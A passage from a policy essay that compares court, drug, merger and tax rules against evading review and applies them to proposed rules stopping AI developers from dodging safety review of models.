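| Is the successful trial, taken alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
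| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, can the successful trial serve as the main evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The vote on biology was the only one without a "no", but a drug can change the biology of a disease without helping the patient. The committee never voted on whether clearing plaque was likely to help patients. An FDA official told its members that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate.

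On 7 April 2021 an expert council inside the FDA also viewed ordinary approval unfavourably. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval, and it granted it on 7 June. The agency acknowledged that the drug's benefit was uncertain but judged that clearing plaque was reasonably likely to produce one. It gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. Three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest.

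The FDA's scientific argument had some basis. Two later drugs that clear amyloid plaque, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. This supports the link between clearing plaque and benefit to patients, but it doesn't show that aducanumab works. About a third of patients on the high dose of aducanumab had swelling in the brain.

The timing is much harder to defend. During the nine months in which the FDA considered ordinary approval, patients needed a treatment just as badly, and the agency already knew that the drug cleared plaque. According to senior FDA officials, the agency switched to a different approval standard only after its council responded unfavourably. The product was the same and the new standard was weaker, so the switch looks a lot like evasion, although the regulator made it rather than the developer.

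Rules that bind only applicants would have done nothing in Biogen's case, because the FDA was the only reviewer and knew about every objection, so Biogen had no earlier refusal to disclose to another reviewer. According to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*, the FDA's own inquiry found the extent of its collaboration with Biogen unusual but their contacts before the application appropriate, a finding that Biogen cited in its defence.

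A later investigation suggests the case was unusual. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) reports that the health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three. In all three, the FDA had approved a drug despite objections from its own reviewers or outside advisers. The inspector general wanted the FDA to define which applications must go to its accelerated approval council. The FDA rejected this but agreed to keep better records of its meetings with companies, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025).

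Aducanumab sold poorly. Biogen halved the initial price of $56,000 a year, but Medicare would pay for the drug only in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so nobody is now likely to find out whether it helps patients. Biogen said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

In 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval (AJMC, 2025). Such a requirement would probably have delayed aducanumab's approval. But the FDA can still change the basis for an approval without asking its advisory committee about the new basis.

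## How do courts stop a barred claim from returning in another form?

Courts have dealt with repeat applicants for much longer than safety regulators have. Someone who loses a case can file it again under another name, before another judge or under another statute, and the court then has to decide whether it is the same case. Some of the most detailed rules on this concern habeas corpus, the procedure prisoners use to ask a court whether their detention is lawful.

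In the United States, state and federal prisoners can bring such a challenge in federal court, usually after their ordinary appeals have failed. In the past, a denial did little to stop them from filing again. The historical notes to the U.S. Code's *Finality of determination* (2023) quote a judge who complained in 1945 that 119 people had filed 597 petitions. The five most frequent filers had submitted 143 of those petitions, and one of the five had submitted 50 in less than five years.

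For decades, judges had discretion to turn such petitions away. Under the wording that applied to state prisoners from 1966, a judge didn't have to hear a repeat application unless it raised something new and the prisoner had not deliberately held it back or otherwise abused the procedure. But by 1991 the Supreme Court had decided that leaving a claim out of the first application could be an abuse even if the prisoner hadn't done it on purpose.

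### The gate that Congress built in 1996

Congress replaced most of this discretion with fixed conditions in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 (AEDPA). A state prisoner who wants to file a second application must now ask a federal appeals court for permission. A panel of three judges decides whether the application appears to meet the conditions. The panel is supposed to decide within 30 days, although most appeals courts treat that limit as advisory. If the panel grants permission, a trial court must check the conditions again before it considers whether the prisoner is right. Neither side can appeal the panel's decision.

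A claim that the prisoner has already presented fails automatically. A new claim can go ahead on only two grounds:

- It relies on a new rule of constitutional law that the Supreme Court has applied to past cases.
- It relies on facts that the prisoner could not have discovered earlier with reasonable effort, and these show by clear and convincing evidence that, without a constitutional error, no reasonable factfinder would have found the prisoner guilty.

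Federal prisoners use a separate procedure, under section 2255 of the same title of the Code, but an appeals panel has to authorise their second attempts too. The grounds are similar but slightly easier to meet. The evidence must be newly discovered and show innocence just as clearly, but the prisoner doesn't have to connect it to a constitutional error.

The panel's task is fairly small because it only decides whether the prisoner may return to court. A trial judge spends time on the rest of the case only if the panel allows it to proceed.

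Congress did not define a "second or successive" application, and the Supreme Court doesn't count every later filing as one. In 2007, for example, it let a man on death row argue in a later filing that he was too mentally ill to be executed, because the question had not been ready for a decision when he filed his first application years earlier. Much of the litigation since 1996 has therefore been about which filings count as second or successive.

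| What the prisoner files after losing | Must an appeals panel authorise it? |
|---|---|
| A motion to reopen the judgment, with a new or repeated claim | Yes |
| A motion to reopen the judgment because of a defect in the first habeas case | No |
| A request within 28 days to correct the judgment | No |
| A new application while the first is on appeal | Yes |
| A first challenge to a new sentence | No |
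| A petition under the older habeas statute, based on a new reading of a criminal law | No court will hear it |

### Motions to reopen or correct a judgment

The losing side in a civil case can ask the judge to reopen a final judgment under Rule 60(b) of the federal court rules, for reasons such as fraud, mistake or new evidence. Habeas cases are civil cases, so a prisoner could use this rule to get around AEDPA's limits, presenting new evidence without a panel's permission and with less proof of innocence than AEDPA requires.

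Aurelio Gonzalez was serving 99 years in Florida for armed robbery when a federal court dismissed his habeas application as two months late. The judge never considered whether his guilty plea was valid. The Supreme Court then interpreted the deadline differently in another prisoner's case, which suggested that the dismissal had been a mistake. Gonzalez asked the trial court to reopen his case.

In *Gonzalez v. Crosby* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the prisoner didn't need a panel's permission to file his motion to reopen. Such a motion counts as a second application if it makes a "claim", meaning a federal reason for overturning the conviction. A prisoner makes a claim by adding a new reason, offering new evidence for an old one, or arguing that the judge was wrong to reject an old one. A prisoner who objects only to "some defect in the integrity of the federal habeas proceedings" doesn't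 make a claim. Such defects include fraud on the court and a mistaken ruling that stopped the judge from considering the case at all.

The difference shows in what the prisoner would gain if the judge granted the motion. Gonzalez would have got a first hearing, while a prisoner with new evidence for a rejected claim is asking for a second.

The distinction is harder to apply when the prisoner blames a lawyer. If a lawyer forgets to include a strong claim in the first application, the prisoner could call this a defect in the proceedings, since a competent lawyer would have raised it. The Court ordinarily treats such a complaint as a request for a second chance to win. Otherwise, almost any omitted claim could return as a complaint about the lawyer. But this means that a prisoner can lose a strong claim because of the lawyer's mistake.

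Gonzalez still lost, because reopening a judgment for the reason he gave requires "extraordinary circumstances". The majority did not think a later change in how courts read the deadline qualified, especially since he had not pursued the point as far as he could. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted the test but dissented from this part of the decision. He would have let the trial judge decide whether to reopen the case, because a mistaken procedural ruling had kept Gonzalez out of federal court without any decision on his claims.

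Looking past a document's title can also hurt someone who acted in good faith. In *Castro v. United States* (2003), a prisoner without a lawyer had filed a motion that did not mention section 2255. The trial court treated it as his first section 2255 motion, so when he later filed one under that name, it counted as his second. The Supreme Court ruled that a judge who relabels a prisoner's filing must first warn him and let him withdraw or change the filing.

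Courts treat a request to correct a judgment differently if it comes quickly. Rule 59(e) gives the losing side 28 days to ask the same judge to fix an error. The Supreme Court held in *Banister v. Davis* (2020) that a prisoner who does this is not filing a second application. The vote was 7 to 2, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the request gives the judge a brief chance to correct mistakes before the judgment becomes final, and doesn't let a prisoner spread claims over several years.

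Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the outcome depended on what the prisoner had called the motion. He read *Gonzalez* as requiring courts to look at what a motion seeks, "not the label slapped onto it". Banister was arguing that the judge had wrongly rejected his claims, and he would have needed a panel's permission to make the same argument under Rule 60(b).

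Alito is right that courts can treat the same text differently under the two rules. However, a prisoner who cites Rule 59(e) must meet its deadline and generally can't use it to raise arguments that were available before the judgment. These limits prevent most of the abuse that the gate is meant to stop. The majority's approach is therefore consistent with judging a filing by its substance, if substance includes when the filing arrives and what it can do.

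### A new application during an appeal

Danny Rivers had a more sympathetic reason to file again. A Texas jury convicted him of sexually abusing a child and possessing child pornography, and a federal court rejected his first habeas application in 2018. While his appeal was pending, he obtained his trial lawyer's file, which contained an investigator's report describing one of the computer documents as "not child porn". The appeals court refused to add the report to the record or send the case back, so Rivers filed a new application with the trial court. He argued that it couldn't count as a second application while the first was still on appeal.

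In *Rivers v. Guerrero* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that once a trial court has entered final judgment on a prisoner's first habeas application, a new claim generally must meet the restrictions on successive applications. This applies whatever the prisoner calls the document, and even if an appeal is under way. Until that judgment, the prisoner can amend the first application.

Two appeals courts had drawn the line at the end of the appeal. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson explained for the Court that this line would let prisoners file any number of new applications before the appeal ended and prolong their cases almost indefinitely. The final judgment is also easy to identify because it has a date. But Rivers had tried to put all his evidence before one court, and the rule treats him the same as a prisoner who holds claims back. The Court left open whether judges could sometimes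 pause the later application until the appeal ends.

### When a new judgment restarts the count

Billy Joe Magwood killed an Alabama sheriff in 1979, and a state court sentenced him to death. On his first habeas application, a federal court upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing because the state judge had ignored evidence about his mental illness. In 1986 the state judge considered that evidence and sentenced him to death again. Magwood then filed another application, arguing that he'd had no fair warning that Alabama law allowed a death sentence for his crime. He could have made that argument against the original sentence but had not.

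In *Magwood v. Patterson* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a resentenced prisoner could raise a claim he had failed to raise against his original sentence. The Court counted habeas applications separately for each judgment, so Magwood's first challenge to his 1986 sentence was a first application. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that "[a]n error made a second time is still a new error," rejecting the state's objection that its judge had only repeated an earlier mistake.

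Thomas gave the example of a prisoner who raises ten valid claims of error. A federal court orders a new trial because of one and never decides the others, and the state court then repeats all ten errors. Thomas thought that if the prisoner's next application counted as a second one, the statute would require judges to dismiss all ten claims.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, would have asked whether the prisoner had a full and fair opportunity to raise the claim earlier. Under that test, a prisoner whose rights the state first violated at resentencing could object, but Magwood couldn't, because he could have raised his claim in 1983. Kennedy also argued that a prisoner could still raise the nine undecided claims in Thomas's example, since repeating a claim that no judge has decided isn't an abuse. He worried more that a small victory over a sentence might let a lawyer search the entire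 trial for new complaints. The majority did not decide whether a new sentence also lets a prisoner challenge the conviction.

Thomas's test is easier to apply because a clerk can check whether there is a new judgment. Kennedy's is closer to the purpose of the gate, but judges would have to work out what each prisoner could have argued years before. The majority also pointed out that other rules remove some repeated claims. For example, a federal court will normally refuse to consider an error that the prisoner did not properly raise in state court.

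### Claims that no court will hear

Thomas's literal reading of the statute helped Magwood. Thirteen years later, he took a similar approach in his majority opinion in *Jones v. Hendrix* (2023), which left a prisoner with no remedy.

Marcus Jones was serving a federal sentence for possessing a gun after a felony conviction. He had already used his one section 2255 motion when the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that this crime requires proof that the defendant knew of the status that barred him from having a gun. The courts in his region had previously rejected that interpretation. If the government couldn't prove that Jones knew, he hadn't committed the crime. But a second motion requires either new evidence or a new constitutional rule. Jones had no new evidence, and the ruling only interpreted a statute.

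Jones turned to section 2241, an older habeas statute. A "saving clause" lets federal prisoners use it when section 2255 is "inadequate or ineffective", as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Access to Habeas Corpus Relief for Federal Inmates* (2023) explains. Most federal appeals courts had let prisoners in roughly his position do this, according to The Federal Docket's *Jones v. Hendrix (U.S. Supreme Court, June 2023)*.

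The Supreme Court ended the practice by six votes to three. Dorf on Law's *En Passant Suspension Clause Originalism in Jones v. Hendrix* (2023) describes how Thomas confined the saving clause to practical obstacles, such as being held too far from the original court to file there. Congress had listed two grounds for a second attempt, so the majority said a prisoner with neither "cannot bring it at all" (quoted by SCOTUSblog). Thomas added that Jones's route would give prisoners with statutory arguments a better remedy than those with constitutional arguments, who still had to meet the limits on second attempts.

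That last argument is serious. If one route admits only the strongest claims and another admits everyone else's, people on the first route are worse off for having stronger claims. But the majority could have avoided that result by reading the saving clause to cover only people who were legally innocent and had never had a real chance to show it. Even the government had argued that people made legally innocent by a new interpretation should keep some remedy.

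Justices Sotomayor and Kagan objected that an innocent person could now lose the right to raise the claim "merely because he previously sought postconviction relief", according to *Federal Court Cannot Review Claims of Legal Innocence, Supreme Court Rules* by the Equal Justice Initiative, which represents prisoners and opposed the decision. Jackson (2023) dissented separately in *Jones v. Hendrix*, arguing that the majority relied on a "negative inference" because Congress had never expressly barred claims like Jones's. She also thought that permanently shutting out a possibly innocent person without hearing the claim raised serious constitutional problems.

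The dissenters have the better argument about fairness. Requiring people to raise everything at once encourages them to prepare properly, but only if they could have raised the point. Jones could have made his argument in his first motion, but the courts that bound his judge had already rejected it. The majority's best reply is that Congress chose how to balance finality against correcting errors, and Congress can change that balance.

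Gates can also shut people out by operating in combination. Michael Bowe pleaded guilty in 2008 to two robbery offences and to using a gun in a "crime of violence", which added ten years to his sentence. The law defined a crime of violence in two ways, one broad and one narrow. The Supreme Court's *Bowe v. United States* (2026) sets out what happened each time he tried to have the ten years removed:

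| Year | What had changed | Why the lower courts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Nothing yet | His crime met the narrow definition, even if the broad one was invalid |
| 2019 | The Supreme Court struck down the broad definition | His crime still met the narrow one under local precedent |
| 2022 | The Supreme Court ruled that attempted robbery falls outside the narrow definition | He had already relied on the 2019 ruling, and the 2022 ruling wasn't constitutional |

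By 2022 Bowe probably had a good argument, but it depended on both rulings, and one was too old and the other was the wrong kind. A court sentencing him today would probably not add the ten years.

In January 2026 a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court held that the automatic bar on repeated claims applies only to state prisoners, because Congress referred specifically to their applications. A federal prisoner can therefore repeat a claim if it meets one of the two grounds for returning. The majority also held that the Court can review a panel's refusal in a federal prisoner's case. It sent the question of whether Bowe qualified back to the appeals court.

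Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that Bowe had brought nearly the same challenge five times, and that it took five minutes to notice. He thought Congress had applied the bar to federal prisoners too, and that judges could hardly meet the 30-day limit without it. The majority answered that very few repeated claims would meet the two grounds and the separate filing deadline. Bowe's case supports the majority to some extent, because his argument had become stronger each time, although he described it in much the same way.

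Jackson agreed with the result. In her view, Congress meant a panel's decision to be final if the panel followed the prescribed process, even if it reached the wrong answer, but not if it used the wrong criteria. The panel in Bowe's case had never applied the right criteria to his request.

### What is a complaint really about?

Courts also have to decide outside habeas cases whether someone has chosen a procedure to avoid a stricter one. *Fry v. Napoleon Community Schools* (2017) concerned a Michigan girl with cerebral palsy whose school would not let her bring her service dog. Her parents sued under laws against disability discrimination. The school argued that they first had to go through the hearings that a separate law provides for special education disputes. Congress requires those hearings even when parents sue under another law, if they want something the special education law could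 give them.

The Supreme Court held that a judge should look at the gravamen of the complaint, meaning what it is essentially about. If the parents are really complaining that their child didn't get a suitable education, they need the hearings first, whether or not they use the word "education". Kagan suggested asking whether the child could have made essentially the same complaint against a public library or theatre, and whether an adult visitor to the school could have made it. If the answer to both is yes, the complaint probably isn't about special education. Both answers are yes for a child who can't get a wheelchair into the building and no for one who needs extra teaching in mathematics.

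Kagan also suggested looking at what the parents did before they sued. If they began the special education hearings and then switched to a lawsuit, the switch may show what the dispute is really about. Alito, joined by Thomas, refused to endorse these clues because he thought they could mislead. Parents might abandon the hearings because they had picked the wrong procedure. That is a fair objection to treating a switch as proof, but a switch is still a good reason to look more closely.

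Whether a claim is barred can also depend on the remedy requested. In *Perez v. Sturgis Public Schools* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a deaf student to seek money under disability law without finishing the special education hearings, because those hearings can't award that kind of compensation. The ruling gives parents who want to avoid the hearings a reason to ask for money.

English courts began with a stricter rule. In *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1983), prisoners at Hull who had lost time off their sentences after disturbances wanted a court to declare that the prison's disciplinary board had treated them unfairly. The usual way to challenge a public body is judicial review, which requires a judge's permission and must normally be sought within three months. The prisoners instead brought ordinary lawsuits, which had neither restriction. The House of Lords, then the country's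 highest court, dismissed the lawsuits. Lord Diplock said it would generally be an abuse of the court's process to use an ordinary lawsuit to evade the protections that judicial review gives public authorities.

The rule stopped the evasion but caused years of argument, some of it in the House of Lords, about which procedure people should have used. The rule was hard to apply when a dispute involved both a public decision and a private right. In 1992, for example, the Lords let a doctor sue in the ordinary way for pay that a public health committee had withheld, even though he was also challenging the committee's decision.

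In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), the Court of Appeal relaxed the approach further. The university had failed a student over alleged plagiarism, and the student sued for breach of contract long after the deadline for judicial review. Lord Woolf held that the form of the lawsuit mattered less than whether bringing it in that way, at that time, was an abuse in all the circumstances. New court rules had also given judges more power to stop weak cases early and to move a case from one procedure to the other, so they had less need to dismiss a case for using the wrong procedure.

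The American test in *Fry* works well when Congress has required one procedure for one kind of grievance, and the judge only has to identify the grievance. The later English approach in *Clark* works well when a dispute could legitimately belong in either procedure, because the court considers whether the choice unfairly removed a protection. But this approach is less predictable, and a public authority can't be sure that its decision is safe once the three months have passed.

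### Telling a judge about earlier attempts

All these tests depend on the judge knowing about the earlier case. In an ordinary lawsuit the other side will usually mention it, but police ask a judge for a wiretap in private, without the suspect there to object. Federal wiretap law (18 U.S.C. § 2518) therefore requires a full statement of every earlier application involving the same people, phones or places, and of what the judge did with each one. The duty covers only applications known to the officials who authorise and make the new one, so if records are poor, an earlier application may go undisclosed. In *United States v. Bellosi* (1974), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of wiretap evidence because the government had not disclosed an earlier application. Courts have usually been more forgiving when the omission was accidental.

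Foreign intelligence surveillance has a stricter rule. If one judge of the special court that handles surveillance applications refuses one, no other judge of that court may hear the same application alone. The judge who refused must write down the reasons, and the government can take the record to a higher court. This allows a mistaken refusal to be corrected while preventing officials from looking for a more favorable judge. The rule doesn't settle how much officials must change an application before it is no longer "the same".

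The Philippines requires disclosure in ordinary lawsuits. Its Supreme Court introduced a certificate against forum shopping in 1991 for cases in the higher courts and extended it to other courts and agencies in 1994. The person suing must swear that they haven't brought the same issues before any other court or agency, or describe any such case still pending. If they learn of one later, they have five days to report it. The person suing, rather than their lawyer, normally has to sign because they are more likely to know what else they have filed.

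Philippine courts generally treat two cases as the same if the parties, rights and requested relief match closely enough that a final judgment in one would settle the other. The penalties depend partly on intent. Leaving out the required certificate against forum shopping can get a case dismissed, usually with permission to file again. Filing a false one is contempt of court, and deliberate forum shopping can get the case permanently dismissed and the lawyer disciplined.

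The certificate takes little effort and makes it risky to lie, but it has led to many disputes about defective signatures. The Philippine Supreme Court has sometimes accepted "substantial compliance" so that a person with a good case doesn't lose it over paperwork. A shared court database, like the system in which EU notified bodies record refused certificates, would be more reliable than an oath.

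### Where the comparison with AI fails

A court's limits on repeat claims protect a decision that is already final. In *Rivers*, the Supreme Court said the habeas restrictions are meant to save judges' time, prevent cases from arriving piece by piece, and make state judgments final within a reasonable time. Finality is valuable because victims and witnesses shouldn't have to relive a crime every few years, and evidence gets worse with age.

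Safety review exists to prevent future harm to people outside the proceedings, so an approval does not deserve the same finality as a court judgment. If a regulator approved Marlow's model Tern and then learned that Tern could shut down a hospital's network, Marlow could not reasonably object that the regulator had already decided the question. A limit on repeated applications would therefore have to protect refusals without making approvals harder to reopen.

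Mistakes also have different consequences for prisoners and developers. A prisoner whom a court wrongly turns away may spend years in prison or be executed, while a developer wrongly refused another review mostly faces delay. Hearing a weak habeas claim again mostly takes up the court's time, since the judge can still reject it, and even a prisoner who wins often gets only a new trial or sentence. But another review of a dangerous model could end with its release. Strict limits on repeat requests are therefore easier to justify for developers than for prisoners.

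In another respect, the rule for developers should be more generous than the one for prisoners. A prisoner can't change the facts of the crime, so new facts are rare and courts can set a high bar for them. A developer can retrain a model, remove an ability or restrict who uses the model, and safety review is supposed to encourage such changes. AEDPA's two grounds would be far too narrow for a model that has really changed.

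Prisoners also often write their own applications, with little legal training and no access to their lawyers' files, so judges have good reason to read these generously and forgive a wrong title. A company that can afford to train an advanced model can afford lawyers to describe the model correctly, so it has far less excuse for omitting an earlier refusal from its application.

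## Which rules would close these routes for AI, and what would they cost?

A limit on repeat applications only works after a refusal, and many of the routes around a safety review avoid the refusal altogether. A developer that files a new model as an update never meets the reviewer who might have stopped it. Lawmakers would therefore also need rules on who classifies a system and who can correct the classification. Five candidates cover most of the routes between them:

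| Rule | Routes it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The strictest plausible review applies until someone other than the developer decides otherwise | Relabelling, false updates, doubtful exemptions | Delay for harmless systems |
| A record of refusals and withdrawals follows a model and its derivatives | Renaming, or finding a reviewer who doesn't know | Confidentiality, and suspicion of safe derivatives |
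| A refusal binds every channel until the original reviewer accepts material new evidence | Other reviewers, exempt forms of release | Mistaken refusals last longer |
| An authority can call in a system that its developer treats as exempt | Splitting, staying under thresholds, honest errors | Uncertainty and political misuse |
| Release requires the reviewer's recorded sign-off | Claimed exemptions, misreported approvals | An overworked reviewer can hold up a release |

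A company that sells software for scheduling interviews shouldn't need to follow any of these rules. Their burden is much easier to justify for the few models that might help someone shut down a power company or make a biological weapon.

### Sign-offs and records

The sign-off rule is the least burdensome of the five. If OpenAI's staff had needed an entry from the safety board before switching on a model in 2023, Sam Altman's account of what the lawyers had decided would not have mattered. Exemptions should also require an entry, with the reviewer's reasons.

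The entry has to identify exactly what the reviewer approved, or a developer could get one version approved and release another. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, can identify the model's weights. But a model can also gain abilities from new tools or more computation per answer, so the entry should limit those.

A record of refusals would extend to AI models the information that EU notified bodies already share about medical devices. A model's refusal would also go on the record of any model that a developer builds from its weights or trains largely on its output. This would affect some harmless models. If Marlow, the invented company, distilled a small translation model from Tern, the hacking model that the regulator refused, Tern's refusal would appear on the translation model's record. That is tolerable if reviewers use the record only to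 decide what to test for.

Publishing the full reasons for a decision could reveal trade secrets or show thieves which model is worth stealing. The public entry could give only the date, the outcome and the type of danger, while reviewers see the full record. Developers might then call their applications "informal consultations" to keep setbacks off the record, so the record should begin when a reviewer receives test results, whatever the developer calls the submission.

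### The strictest plausible review

Defaulting to strict review would do the most to stop relabelling, but it would also cause the most delay. The default should apply when the stricter channel is plausible, which has to mean that an informed reviewer could reasonably put the system there, since almost any software could conceivably be dangerous. A small classification office could then have, say, ten working days to decide which channel applies.

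If the developer's own classification stands when the office misses its deadline, as at the FDA, a developer can send thousands of pages in the last week and wait. If a missed deadline triggers the strict review instead, officials can punish a company by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer's classification stand for models well below the dangerous level. Above that level, the strict review would begin, and the developer could ask an appeals panel to order a decision within five days.

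Some changes can't wait even ten days. Suppose users of Wren, Marlow's approved model, discover a phrase that makes it reveal other customers' files. Marlow should be able to release a repair immediately, notify the office the same day and have the change classified afterwards. A developer could abuse this exception by releasing a more capable model as a repair, because nearly every new version fixes something. The exception should therefore cover only changes that repair a fault, remove an ability or restrict access. Marlow would have to keep the old version so that a reviewer could run both on the same tests, and withdraw the repair if it had made Wren more dangerous.

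A second emergency exception might let defenders use a model the reviewer had refused to approve during a serious attack. Hospitals could use Tern for 30 days to find the flaws that criminals were exploiting, while Marlow logged everything the hospitals did. Developers would be tempted to claim a new emergency each time the 30 days ran out, so only the reviewer should be able to extend the exception.

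### Refusals, appeals and political misuse

If a refusal binds every channel, the developer needs a realistic way to get it lifted. Material new evidence could include retraining, a real restriction on who has access, or proof that the original test was faulty. A new name or a better score on another benchmark wouldn't count. The developer should have to repeat the test the model failed, and the reviewer should decide within ten working days whether the evidence is material.

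The original reviewer may be wrong and unwilling to admit it, so an appeal should go to different experts, who see the whole record and can order their own tests. As in the earlier numerical example, a second review as demanding as the first can approve many safe systems that were wrongly refused while letting through few unsafe ones. A developer allowed to appeal repeatedly or choose its panel could again look for a favorable reviewer, so it should get one appeal per refusal, before a panel drawn by lot. Sixty days might be enough for the appeal. The refusal should stay in force during that time, because model weights can't be recalled once they are published.

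Political misuse is a stronger objection, particularly to the call-in power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. It says the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report from an expert-led evaluation, and that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. Cato opposes an FDA for AI, but it concedes that a formal process would at least require published reasons and a chance to appeal. It argues that the informal process is in some ways worse than licensing.

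This is a good argument for writing the call-in power into law with narrow limits. Officials should have to name the suspected danger, publish their reasons within a few days, and release the model after 30 days unless an independent panel agrees to an extension. They also shouldn't be able to call in the same model again on the same facts, or they could keep a critic's product off the market indefinitely. A developer might try to run out the 30 days by withholding documents, so the count should pause until the developer produces them.

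In the United States, Congress would have to create most of these powers. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept approval regulation for AI models, but an agency would need clear authority from a new statute. They expect administrative procedure to be the greatest difficulty, because it may be too slow for AI. They also advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If a developer has no right to release a model before it is approved, the developer would have a better claim to a hearing when a regulator withdraws an approved model than when it refuses to approve one, because only the withdrawal takes away something the developer already had.

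### How merger law deals with avoidance

Specific rules always leave gaps, which other fields fill with a general anti-avoidance rule. In the United States, companies must notify the government of acquisitions above a certain value and wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. Under Rule 801.90, if the parties use a transaction or device to avoid this duty, the government disregards it and applies the law to the substance of the deal.

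The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives the example of a buyer who wants a chain of twenty hardware shops when the threshold is $50 million. The parties sign five contracts, each for four shops at $12 million, and complete them on successive days. Each sale is below the threshold, but the rule treats them as one sale of $60 million.

A recent case shows how the government tries to prove purpose. In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical, which was developing a heart valve, from Genesis MedTech for $115 million plus later payments worth about $1.8 million. The threshold for notifying the government was $119.5 million. Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis. If even $2.7 million of that investment was really payment for JC Medical, the companies should have notified the government. The day after the purchase, Edwards signed a deal to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's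 only competitor in US trials of this type of valve.

According to the United States' *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Genesis valued JC Medical at $125–150 million and wouldn't accept a price below the threshold. One email contained the proposed terms for both the purchase and the investment and described them as parts of a single transaction. Edwards told JenaValve that the purchase needed no review because it was "below the threshold! Intentional". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that the companies had agreed to settle for $12 million but denied wrongdoing, so no court has tested this evidence.

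Few companies will be so candid. The law firm Debevoise, in *Record Fines of $12 Million for Avoiding HSR Filings* (2026), advises deal teams to have counsel review their descriptions of a deal's structure. The advice is reasonable, but it will probably make the next company's emails less revealing.

A deal's structure can also reveal its purpose when it makes little sense otherwise. In 2016 Toshiba needed to record the sale of its medical subsidiary to Canon before its financial year ended, which left no time for a merger review. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019) describes how a specially created company paid about $900 for all the voting shares, while Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options to take over later. The companies admitted that merger reviews had made a direct sale impossible in time. Each paid $2.5 million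 to settle.

Toshiba had a real business reason for wanting the money quickly, but that was no defence. The FTC explained that the test is whether the benefit of a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. A tax saving unrelated to the filing is acceptable, even if the structure also avoids a review. This test would be useful for AI. If a company says it skipped a review because a release was for "research", a regulator could ask what the company gained from that form of release apart from avoiding the review.

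The anti-avoidance rule applies only if the substance of the deal is above the threshold. An investor who buys fewer shares purely to avoid review hasn't broken the rule, since the smaller purchase is real. Similarly, if an AI law depended only on training computation, Marlow could distil Tern into a small model that really did use little computation, and the rule wouldn't help because it applies only to the trigger lawmakers chose.

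The penalties are modest too. At $53,088 a day, Edwards and Genesis each faced a maximum of about $38 million. The National Law Review calculates that Edwards paid around 25% of its maximum and Genesis 5%. Even the maximum would have been about 4% of the $945 million Edwards had agreed to pay for JenaValve. A court later blocked that purchase, and that probably cost Edwards more than the fine.

Another part of the settlement would suit AI better. The United States' *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that, for five years, Edwards must notify the FTC of any acquisition in this field, however small. An AI developer that deliberately misclassified a model could similarly lose the right to classify its own models for five years.

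### The British tax rule

The UK's general anti-abuse rule for tax gives the taxpayer more protection. Under the *Finance Act 2013*, an authority must first show that it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement. The test is objective, so the authority doesn't need direct evidence of intent. The arrangement must also be abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Relevant signs include contrived steps, an attempt to exploit a gap in the law, and a result that conflicts with the law's policy.

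HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) calls this second test "double reasonableness". The taxpayer wins if a sensible person could defend the arrangement, even if another could condemn it. HMRC, the tax authority, has the burden of proof and must get an independent panel's opinion before it can make a final decision to apply the rule. It then makes a just and reasonable adjustment, which isn't necessarily the one that raises the most tax.

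The panel partly addresses the complaint that such rules are vague. HMRC publishes opinions, such as its *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* on a scheme for disguising pay, so that people can recognise abusive arrangements. A panel for AI could build up similar examples of what counts as an update or a research release. Lists of permitted practices would give more certainty, but developers would design their releases to fit them. The FTC recently ended a similar safe harbour for special dividends (one-off payments to a company's owners) and said that no feature of a deal is automatically justified.

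The British rule is too generous to developers to be used for deciding which safety review applies. HMRC's adjustments take effect only after it completes the procedure. That works for tax because the money can usually be collected later, but a dangerous model could be on thousands of computers by then. For AI, the stricter review should apply at once, whatever the developer's purpose, but double reasonableness would be a fair standard for a large fine.

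### Regulating the developer as a whole

Many of these disputes are about whether a model is new, changed or exempt. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model, which would avoid most of these disputes. Under its sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

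Such a developer might have to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and how it had tested for them. It would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new way of combining old ones.

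This closes several routes. Marlow would gain nothing by calling Tern a version of Wren, keeping it for internal use or training it just below a computation threshold. A regulator could also consider Marlow's models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine two models that might be dangerous only in combination, a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge.

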